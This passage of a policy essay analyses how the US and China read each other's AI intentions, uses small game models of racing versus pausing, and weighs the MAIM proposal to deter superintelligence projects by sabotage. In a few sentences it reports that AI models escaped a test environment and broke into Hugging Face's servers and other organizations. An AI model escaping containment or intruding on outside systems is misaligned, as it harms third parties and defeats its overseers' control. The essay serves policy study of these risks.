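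The stronger objection to the warmth is that it lets both governments put off harder subjects. Their September texts on AI don't mention how large a lead each would tolerate, or what each would do if a rival came close to superintelligence. A hotline for accidents would not convey that either, because a deliberate breakthrough is not an accident. The leaders can reasonably begin with easier matters, and a public red line might harden positions that are still flexible. But a year of friendly meetings has given each government very little information about what the other would fight to prevent, and the lack of quarrels on that subject doesn't show that they agree.

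Trump also tied his assurance to himself and Xi, so it would lose its value when either left office. China's reaction to the first data centre that loses its licence will be better evidence, but it will show only how much China will give up to keep renting chips.

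## What each side infers from the other's AI companies and officials

On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed calls for a pause in AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He was about to lead the American side in AI talks with China, and as far as public reports show, neither government had asked the other to slow down. Unless he had secret intelligence, he was inferring how China would respond from what its officials write and its companies build. Chinese observers judge American intentions similarly, from presidential remarks and product launches.

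His remark combines claims that need separate evidence. China may want to match the best American models without aiming at superintelligence. It may also be racing now but willing to stop if the United States did. There is good evidence that China wants to stay close to the frontier, much less evidence that its government is pursuing superintelligence, and almost no evidence that it would refuse a pause that bound both countries.

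### AlphaGo and the Chinese military

Wenquan Xiao (2025), in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used more than 11,000 Chinese military publications to test whether AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind released in 2016, had changed what Chinese officers wrote about. Because interest in AI might have been rising anyway, Xiao used the synthetic control method. This compares publications on AI with a combination of other series that AlphaGo should not have affected, weighted to match the AI series before the release. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. Xiao found a significant increase in the Chinese military's publications on AI and called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment" for China, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

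The increase shows that AlphaGo caught the military's attention, but not what officers concluded from it. Xiao read the publications and found that the officers writing in them used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power. DeepMind was based in London and had built a program to play a board game, but an American company owned it, and a state can buy or commandeer what its companies make. Patell and Guest warn that rivals may imagine closer links between AI companies and Washington than exist, but they also report that the Pentagon has since made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The officers' inference about capability was reasonable, but they could not learn from AlphaGo what the United States wanted to do with such programs.

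A Pentagon analyst who noticed Chinese officers suddenly writing about military AI after AlphaGo could have taken this as evidence of a Chinese plan, when the officers were reacting to a London company's program. *The US factor in Chinese perceptions of militarized AI*, a review of Chinese-language scholarship, finds that Chinese strategists use the United States as both a benchmark and a model to copy, and that American success in AI has become a main source of their anxiety. If so, some of what looks like Chinese ambition is a response to American products.

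Americans treat Chinese companies in the same way. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of Chinese AI, counts at least seven developers with formidable systems and says the Communist Party treats those systems as instruments of great-power competition. Chinese state media encourage this reading. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in Global Times, calls Moonshot AI's large model Kimi K3 a member of the "China team". The Party has more power over Chinese companies than Washington has over American ones. But *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that officials in Beijing do not fully control these companies, so the release of a new Chinese model does not necessarily reflect a decision by the Chinese state.

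### What Chinese observers make of "winning the race"

American officials have given Chinese observers plenty of reason to think that the United States will not slow down. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for "global dominance". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that AI systems may not do what people intend. On 26 September 2026, just after Xi's visit to Washington, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". According to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), he said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He also opposed combining the two countries' efforts, saying that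 a leader does not "open it up".

A Chinese official could quote that as proof that the Americans won't pause. This would be better evidence than Bessent had for the reverse, because Trump was the head of the US government and was talking about its own policy.

Chinese commentators draw several conclusions from such talk. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, thinks that Washington has moved from governing innovation to competing strategically, and that talk of winning the race now dominates its policy discussions. The Chinese news site Guancha, introducing an interview with a Fudan University scholar in *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), describes a campaign, begun under the first Trump administration, to hem in China's high-technology industries. Guancha also describes American alarm at Chinese models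 as close to panic. On that reading, race talk shows fear of losing as much as a drive for superintelligence.

Other commentators see recklessness. People's Daily (2026) published a conversation in which its commentator Peng Fei said that some developed countries had "floored the accelerator" on superintelligence. Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, answered that it was better to slow down a little and get safety right. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried the conversation in English under the subtitle "Better slow than sorry".

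That view gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhong (2026) cited the break-in as an example of what happens when a country leaves AI to the market and neglects safety. The article, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), appeared on the website of Qiushi, the Party's theory journal. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, supposes that the Party fears an American laboratory rushing out an uncontrollable model more than it fears its own companies. The think tank is guessing at private opinion, but Zhong's article is consistent with its guess.

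State media would criticize American policy whether or not Chinese leaders were frightened, so these articles are weak evidence of fear. They also tend to leave out that senators and lobbyists invoke China to argue against regulating AI companies. A politician who says the United States must beat China may mean only that he opposes a state AI safety law. Trump has since made such talk even harder to interpret. On 29 September he ordered federal agencies to use his term "super intelligence" for AI in their documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

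### The case that China means to match the United States

In 2017 China's government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. Yu, who heads a major Chinese research academy for information technology, reported in Qiushi in May 2026 that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question for the country (*准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, "Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"). The Jamestown Foundation (2025) argues that it would be a mistake to think the Party is indifferent to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. It says the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale.

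Some leaders of Chinese AI companies have explicitly named AGI or superintelligence as a goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming (Eddie Wu), said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. According to American Affairs, the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu, two other Chinese developers, have each said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models, which is also the usual American plan.

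By late 2026 Chinese laboratories were also talking openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". If such a process works, a small lead could grow quickly, so Americans who hear this have some reason to worry. But jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have started to take AGI seriously, though not yet superintelligence.

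Failed forecasts are another reason not to dismiss Chinese ambitions. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects failed predictions from Western forums, including one that China had neither the resources nor "any interest" in competing over AGI. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a seemingly lower cost, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that the release surprised many national security officials. The collection also notes a surprise in the other direction, when people who had expected a secret Chinese crash programme instead saw companies publish their models for anyone to download.

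Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but this is poor evidence of how determined they are. American controls limit the chips they can buy, so China would spend less whether or not it badly wanted to lead. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?"), published in *Hongqi Wengao*, another Party journal, Yang Jianlei names advanced training chips as a bottleneck and regrets China's habit of following others' breakthroughs. Yang wants China to lead instead, by a route that relies less on piling up computing power.

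### The case that the race is largely an American story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive statement of national AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The initiative aims to spread AI through existing industries to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like the end point of a race. The two plans are better evidence than speeches because officials across China use them to decide what to fund.

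The Chinese state has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step that an article in Transformer describes as necessary for any serious government attempt at AGI on the American model. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion when the article appeared, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think it will need a body. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an analysis according to which the story of a US-China race for global dominance is largely "a fiction" and the real race is between American companies.

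These companies have profited from the story. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking military contracts, and Palantir won one worth up to $10 billion. In 2024, opponents of a California bill to require safety testing said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report that OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

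Having a financial motive to make a claim does not make the claim false, and Chinese executives have the same motive as American ones. Alibaba sells computing power and Zhipu has to attract investors, so both gain by promising AGI. Anyone who discounts Altman's statements about China because he was raising money should also discount Wu's statements about superintelligence.

Transformer's article also appeared before the two governments had agreed to talk about AI, and the evidence has changed since. Kimi K3, released that summer, was the largest model available for download, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Zhipu's hopes for self-training are even more recent. It is now hard to argue that Chinese companies are uninterested in the frontier. That argument still holds for the Chinese government, which has not published a plan for superintelligence or, as far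 as anyone has shown, gathered the chips to build it.

### Qiushi on an "intelligence explosion"

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Qiushi published a warning about humans losing control of AI. According to a summary by jacquesthibs, the article said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. That spring, he had told Transformer that the Party thought about AI in "a very instrumental way", as a means to its economic and political goals.

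Readers disagree about what the article means. Some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", more loosely as a burst of intelligence, which could describe any period of fast progress. In English, the term usually means AI improving itself faster and faster. Readers also disagree about whether the article announces a change in the leadership's thinking or expresses the journal's own view. The article did not call for AI development to slow down.

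Party journals publish a range of opinions within limits. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, which appeared in the Chinese military's newspaper in 2025, explains that the newspaper's editors check what they print against military and Party positions. But the article ran on page seven, in a section for discussion, and an editor's approval shows that an opinion is acceptable, not that it is policy. Qiushi had carried Yu's article on competition in May and a pen-name commentary, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a human tool"; Wen, 2026), in July. An American who read only the May issue would have seen China as a rival bent on winning, while the November issue alone would have suggested a possible partner.

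The timing weakens the evidence further, because a leadership would allow such an article before a summit whether it feared losing control of AI or merely wanted to look responsible. A leadership that considered the danger a foreign fantasy, or an American trick to hold China back, would be less likely to allow it. The article is therefore fairly good evidence that Chinese leaders tolerate serious talk of catastrophe. It also fits Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes one from July.

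Chinese leaders might not be willing to slow down, however. In the article where he blamed American policy for the Hugging Face break-in, Zhong also wrote that the answer to such risks was "by no means" to refuse to develop AI, and that countries should speed up its governance as they develop it. Both Zhong and Xi talk about controlling AI, but neither suggests building it more slowly, which Bessent could fairly cite in his favour.

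### Whether China would refuse to pause

Bessent's claim could mean that China would keep going even if the United States stopped and could prove it, or that China will not stop first. The second reading is very likely true, but it is also true of the United States and gives neither country a reason to reject a joint pause.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to work out when each meaning holds. Two states, one ahead and one behind, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of reaching it first but carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. The result depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible, and above all how bad they think a loss of control would be.

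A simplified version with invented figures shows the logic from China's side. In it, winning safely is worth 1 to China, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −5. The winner causes a catastrophe 15% of the time if it raced and never if it paused. China wins 30% of the time if both states make the same choice, 80% if it races alone, and 5% if it pauses alone.

| Average value to China | The United States pauses | The United States races |
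|---|---|---|
| **China pauses** | 0.30 | −0.66 |
| **China races** | 0.08 | −0.50 |

This China does best by pausing if the United States pauses and racing if the United States races. If China instead put the loss from a catastrophe at only 2, it would race whatever the United States did, because even if the United States paused, racing would be worth 0.44 to China and pausing still 0.30. Bessent fears this second kind of China. But both kinds race as long as the United States is racing, so he cannot tell from Chinese progress in AI which kind he is dealing with.

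The most important factor in this game is how bad Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be. The Qiushi article is therefore relevant, even though it does not mention slowing down. Roussel and colleagues also find that the temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level. If Chinese laboratories keep catching up, Bessent's claim could become truer than it was in September.

Better evidence for his claim would be China refusing a specific offer that bound both countries and that both could check, or trying to speed up while American companies had stopped. There was a brief chance to look for the second in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic paused training on new models after their models had hacked other organizations. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same month, but the pauses were short, nobody had asked Moonshot to wait, and most of the work on a model is done before its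 release. The release is therefore almost no evidence of what China would do in a longer, agreed pause.

Supporters of racing have relied on weaker evidence. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which used Alibaba's superintelligence plans and investments of over $53 billion to argue against an American moratorium. Those plans show what one Chinese company wants to do while everyone else is racing, and they were not a response to any offer from Washington.

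There is also some evidence against Bessent's view. About a week before his remark, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. According to a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, the broadcaster asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition", insisted that any rules apply to American companies too, and raised the possibility of joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. The post committed China to nothing, so a stalling government could also have allowed it. But it suggested terms that American negotiators could have explored, and Bessent spoke as if China had already refused.

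His remark may also be self-fulfilling. If the United States races because it expects China to race, China has to race even if it would otherwise have paused, and Americans then take its behaviour as proof that Bessent was right. Arbel and Tokson call the idea of a race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. It works much like Jervis's spiral.

Bessent's remark could also weaken those in China who might have argued for a pause. In the summer of 2025, Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when Washington published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. That is one person's complaint, but Bessent's remark would plausibly have the same effect, because Chinese leaders heard the man in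 charge of the American talks rule out a pause in advance.

Bessent was answering Americans who wanted to slow down, and he would probably have said the same thing whatever he believed about China. The Center for American Progress notes that a reader could take his words to mean Chinese cooperation would change the American position. By the time of the Shenzhen summit, Trump was telling reporters that he and Xi would agree on "joint guardrails", so the American position may have been softer than it sounded in September.

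### What companies signal by their conduct

Both companies and governments produce evidence about whether a country will slow down. CSET made an early version of this argument in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper on costly signals that includes a case study of how companies develop and release language models. CSET warned that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals from an industry they do not know well. It also advised public and private leaders to give compatible messages, which make commitments easier to believe. Events in 2025 and 2026 support the warnings, and American leaders ignored the advice.

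A release gives rivals information even if the company doesn't mean it to. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model designed to reason at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this method would work, but nobody outside the company knew whether it would work on a large scale. OpenAI kept the details to itself, but as Arbel and Tokson point out, the release showed that the method did work at scale, so competitors could pursue it with confidence. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

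Washington then treated R1 much as Chinese officers had treated AlphaGo. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, used this one Chinese company's product to argue about how strictly the United States should regulate its own companies. He said R1 showed that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's safety order.

Holding a model back is harder to interpret. In 2026 the US government applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them off the market for weeks, and OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Someone in Beijing could read this as caution about dangerous systems or as another attempt to keep powerful technology from China. Americans faced the same difficulty in July, when Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. The regulators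 may have feared misuse or wanted to keep an advantage.

Calls to slow down should be the clearest signals. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate pacing "as soon as possible", and OpenAI's chief scientist wrote of coordinating to slow down as needed, but neither company adopted a formal pause.

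A company gives up little by endorsing a letter, and one in the lead might welcome a freeze that kept it there. The July pauses were more convincing because they used up expensive time. But OpenAI and Anthropic stopped to repair their own safeguards, and they largely restarted once they had. That shows they will accept some delay to avoid an accident, but not whether they would accept one to reassure China. On 29 September several American companies also signed a voluntary safety agreement with the White House, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, which constrains them only if breaking it would do them significant harm.

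Chinese reactions were mixed. Some media reported the warnings as news. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated a Global Times report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade. Guancha's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm") reported the scientist's admission that no laboratory had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning such systems. A Chinese reader could conclude from these reports that American laboratories were frightened, or that they were building something they could not control and intended to continue.

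Others distrusted the AI developers calling for caution. The state broadcaster's post attacked Anthropic by name and asked why China should restrict its models before Washington had investigated its own companies. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls against China, so Chinese officials could easily see its interest in pacing as another attempt to hold China back. The Chinese-language science writer Fang Shimin (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* ("How dangerous will AI really be?"), dismissed the idea that AI would exterminate humanity, though he thought self-improving systems could cause a disaster. He repeated a joke by Hugging Face's chief executive that hearing AI developers describe the danger of AI is like hearing an air-conditioner salesman talk about global warming.

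Three days before the companies signed their commitment, Trump said the United States would not be putting on brakes. A Chinese observer who believed that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down would still have had to ask whether Trump would let them agree to it with China.

### What the laboratories infer about foreign rivals

American AI companies also make claims about China, and politicians repeat them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The date matches China's 2017 plan, which set a goal of world leadership in AI but was not a decision to build superintelligence. OpenAI made the claim in a submission in which it also asked for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that China could surpass the United States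 economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. His warning concerns what China could do with such a system and is not evidence that China is trying to build one.

The best evidence comes from the companies' own records. Anthropic has documented what it calls industrial-scale campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to distil its models, with more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A company can observe such behaviour directly, and it takes enough effort to show that Chinese developers badly want the abilities of the best American models.

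This copying is much weaker evidence that Chinese companies would race ahead if American companies stopped. A developer that learns by copying the leader has less to copy once the leader pauses, and might slow down whether it wanted to or not. But Chinese companies now have strong models of their own and talk of letting those models do the training, so they may need American models less each year. Bessent would have to know what Chinese developers would do without Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's records of how much they took can't establish that.

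## Threatening to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project

Two governments that do not trust each other to pause could instead try to make racing pointless. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to disable any project that comes close. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their proposal depends on states reading each other's resolve correctly. A government that misjudged what its rival would tolerate, or whether the rival would carry out its threat, could provoke the attack it was trying to avoid. Sabotage could probably slow a superintelligence project, but critics have good reasons to doubt that states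 could agree on what would justify an attack or detect it in time.

### From covert sabotage to open war

A state with sole control of superintelligence might overwhelm its rivals, and if it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before either could happen, and that because every government can foresee this, none would dare to bid openly for dominance.

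The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, acknowledges that the two work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state acts before its rival has done any harm, which the paper compares to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The state must therefore judge whether its rival is about to become dangerous without having complete evidence.

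The sabotage would escalate in steps. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), summarizes them. The last column of the table below is an inference about how each step would look to the target.

| Step | Likely effect on the project | What the target could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run | Some lost work | Very little, if it mistakes the damage for a fault |
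| Open cyberattack | Some disabled hardware and a delay | A rival objects and has some means to interfere |
| Physical attack on data centres | A large loss of computing power | The rival will risk war |
| Attacks on targets unrelated to AI | Perhaps none, but a heavy price for the state | The rival considers its survival at stake |

Starting with milder measures gives the target a chance to back down. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want the two sides to discuss their red lines, let each other inspect data centres, and build those centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

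A threat of sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows roughly what would trigger it, the threatening state can see when the rival is getting close to that point, and the rival believes the threat.

### What would count as crossing the line

The proposal draws the line at an "intelligence recursion", which begins when a large number of AI systems develop the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. They consider such a recursion the most plausible route to AI dominance and a plausible way to lose control of superintelligence.

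This definition is clear enough, but it would be hard to tell when it had been met. Suppose AI systems do 60% of a laboratory's research in one year, 80% in the next and 95% in the year after, while people still choose which experiments to fund. Nobody could say which day the recursion began. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think its early stages are arguably visible already, because coding agents do so much of the engineering. A laboratory that wanted to avoid sabotage could keep a few people in the process and truthfully say that its research was not fully autonomous.

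MIRI compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response. It adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. Training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research. Developers can then extend a finished model's abilities with further training, or with software that lets it act on its own, and they cannot fully foresee the results. A company might therefore cross the line without planning to.

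By contrast, Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack.

Critics disagree about how fast the dangerous stage would go, and this affects which problem is worse. MIRI thinks a recursion might be over before a rival could respond. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organization, argues that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single moment will justify an attack. MAIM works best between these extremes, and Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put a recursion at months to years. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, IAPS likewise thinks a takeoff of that length would probably give China time to notice and respond.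 An unexpected algorithmic breakthrough might catch China off guard, but IAPS would be surprised by one because progress has been fairly steady. Steady progress makes it more likely that a rival will have time to act, but it also makes it harder to identify when to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence how people behave.

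Neither comparison fits well. Both sides would recognize a national blackout, even if they disagreed about how to respond, and rivals may have had other reasons for not attacking the grid. A court can decide what is reasonable when people disagree, but Washington and Beijing have no such court. Hendrycks and Khoja's better answer is that regular talks could gradually make a vague line clearer. The AI dialogue that the two governments agreed to in 2026 could do this, but they have not mentioned sabotage or a limit on automated research in anything they have published about it.

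### Who could see a rival approach it

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China could not watch each other's laboratories well enough. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but they do not reliably show how close a laboratory is to superintelligence. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud service, American analysts might conclude that it was about to pull ahead. They might also miss a new model design that needed little extra hardware. An agency that counted only chips would have underestimated DeepSeek, whose R1 made up for a smaller budget partly with better algorithms.

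A monitor also has to follow many laboratories, some with several sites. According to the article, China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies must assist their government when asked. But Chinese companies publish more of their models, which gives the Americans some evidence. Published models show what a company could build some months ago, but not what it is running internally now, and a recursion would happen internally.

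Each side would also have reasons to mislead the other. A state that feared sabotage would understate its progress, while a company looking for investors would overstate it. Spying can't easily correct these misleading claims, because an agent who copies a laboratory's files to see how advanced it is looks the same as one who is stealing its methods. AI Frontiers therefore predicts that the monitoring itself will increase tension.

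Sabotage could even mislead the state that suffers it about its own strength. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike aircraft or missiles, so rivals will probably disagree about who is stronger. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an earlier cyberattack had compromised it. If China damaged an American military system without the Americans noticing, they would overestimate their strength and be more willing to fight. In Fearon's terms, covert sabotage gives one side private information about the balance of power and so makes war more likely.

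Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers would exist in any race to superintelligence. A frightened government with poor information might attack even if nobody had ever written about MAIM. This is a fair point against critics who blame the proposal for the fear. But adopting MAIM as policy would also increase the danger, since each side would prepare more attacks and assign more officials to look for reasons to launch them.

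Their solution is inspection, including ways to verify where chips are and AI tools that could check data centres without exposing everything inside. They argue that governments will not accept such measures without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish violations it can't detect, and it would need the inspections to detect them. MIRI says a state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that would be blackmail, and a rival would have reason to resist it.

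### False alarms when real breakouts are rare

Nobody knows how often such monitoring would go wrong, so the figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose an American agency examines 1,000 suspicious developments at Chinese laboratories over several years, and 10 of them are real breakouts, meaning the start of an intelligence recursion. If the agency raises the alarm for 90% of the real breakouts and only 5% of the 990 harmless developments, it will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones.

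The agency could set a stricter standard and raise the alarm for 60% of breakouts and 1% of harmless developments. Or it could keep the original standard but wait until two independent sources agree.

| Rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Breakouts missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, original standard | 9 | 50 | 1 | 15% |
| One source, stricter standard | 6 | 10 | 4 | 38% |
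| Two independent sources | 8 | 2 | 2 | 77% |

A second independent source helps more than a stricter standard of evidence, but independent sources are hard to find. If a satellite photographs a large new data centre and a spy reports a large order of chips, both may be observing the same harmless cloud service.

A government might attack even if it knew that most of its alarms were false. Under the first rule there are 5.5 false alarms for every real one. If leaders think that missing a breakout is more than 5.5 times as bad as attacking a harmless project, attacking at every alarm is the better choice on average, even though about 85% of their attacks will be mistakes. If an attack stops a breakout only half the time, missing one has to be more than 11 times as bad to justify the same choice. Leaders who believe that losing the race would end their state could easily accept either ratio.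 AI Frontiers predicts that this reasoning will spread as each side comes to fear the other's alarms and considers attacking first. Mazarr quotes an earlier essay he wrote with two colleagues, which warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

The escalation ladder reduces this danger. A government that doubts an alarm can disrupt one training run and wait for more information, which does much less harm than a mistaken airstrike. But because minor sabotage has smaller consequences, a government would also use it on weaker evidence, so its rival would suffer many small attacks for things it had not done.

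### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that advanced AI projects are easy to damage. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to hide easily underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

Mazarr objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. MIRI doubts that subtler methods would do much better. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. AI hardware would be harder to attack in this way, because it comes in different types and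 belongs to different organizations, some of which could switch it off. These arguments are compatible with Hendrycks and Khoja's, because a saboteur can probably damage a large AI programme without being able to stop it.

The rival also has to believe that the state would carry out its threat, and the most credible steps on the escalation ladder are the ones that would accomplish least. Minor sabotage is credible because it takes few resources, can be denied, and is something intelligence agencies and cyber commands already prepare for. A threat to bomb data centres is less credible because it would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory over software that its government might call a commercial product.

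Letting earlier advances pass makes the problem worse. Washington and Beijing have watched each other's laboratories progress from chatbots to systems that do part of the research, and have responded with export controls and protests. Scholars dispute how much a state's record affects its credibility, but a laboratory that has taken ten such steps without being attacked will expect to take the next one safely. That expectation could be wrong, as was the American expectation in 1950 that China would stay out of the Korean War. A state that cares only about the last step has no reason to fight over the earlier ones, so its patience reveals little about what it would do at the last. However, its rival can't tell whether it is waiting or has acquiesced, and a warning at the last step would look much like the earlier protests that no attack had followed.

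### When racing would still pay

A state might believe the threat and race anyway. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, so if the two losses are about equal, it might as well race.

A prisoner's dilemma makes the objection more precise. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses one to set out the case for racing before arguing against it. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both do better if neither races than if both do. The paper's argument depends only on the order of these numbers, but fixed values show what a threat of sabotage would have to achieve.

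Suppose state B is not racing, and state A can either stop and get a payoff of 3 or race alone and risk sabotage. The table shows how likely successful sabotage must be for A to do better by stopping. The larger prize and the values after sabotage are invented.

| What A is left with after sabotage | If winning is worth 4 | If winning is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, the same as stopping | No probability below 100% is enough | No probability below 100% is enough |
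| 2, somewhat worse than stopping | More than 50% | More than 94% |
| 0, much worse than stopping | More than 25% | More than 85% |

The top row shows Rehman and his colleagues' objection. The right-hand column shows a problem that MIRI emphasizes. If superintelligence is as valuable as the case for MAIM assumes, a state will give up only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Since sabotage probably can't be that reliable, the threat would also have to include punishment severe enough to leave the state much worse off. That means going to the top of the ladder, which increases the risk of war. MIRI acknowledges that cautious leaders might still hesitate to gamble a huge investment, even if racing had the better average result.

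Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on defences, which leaves less for research. If the threat applies mainly to recursion, the state may also choose a safer method. These would be real benefits, but this is a weaker claim than the original one, that no power would dare to try for a monopoly.

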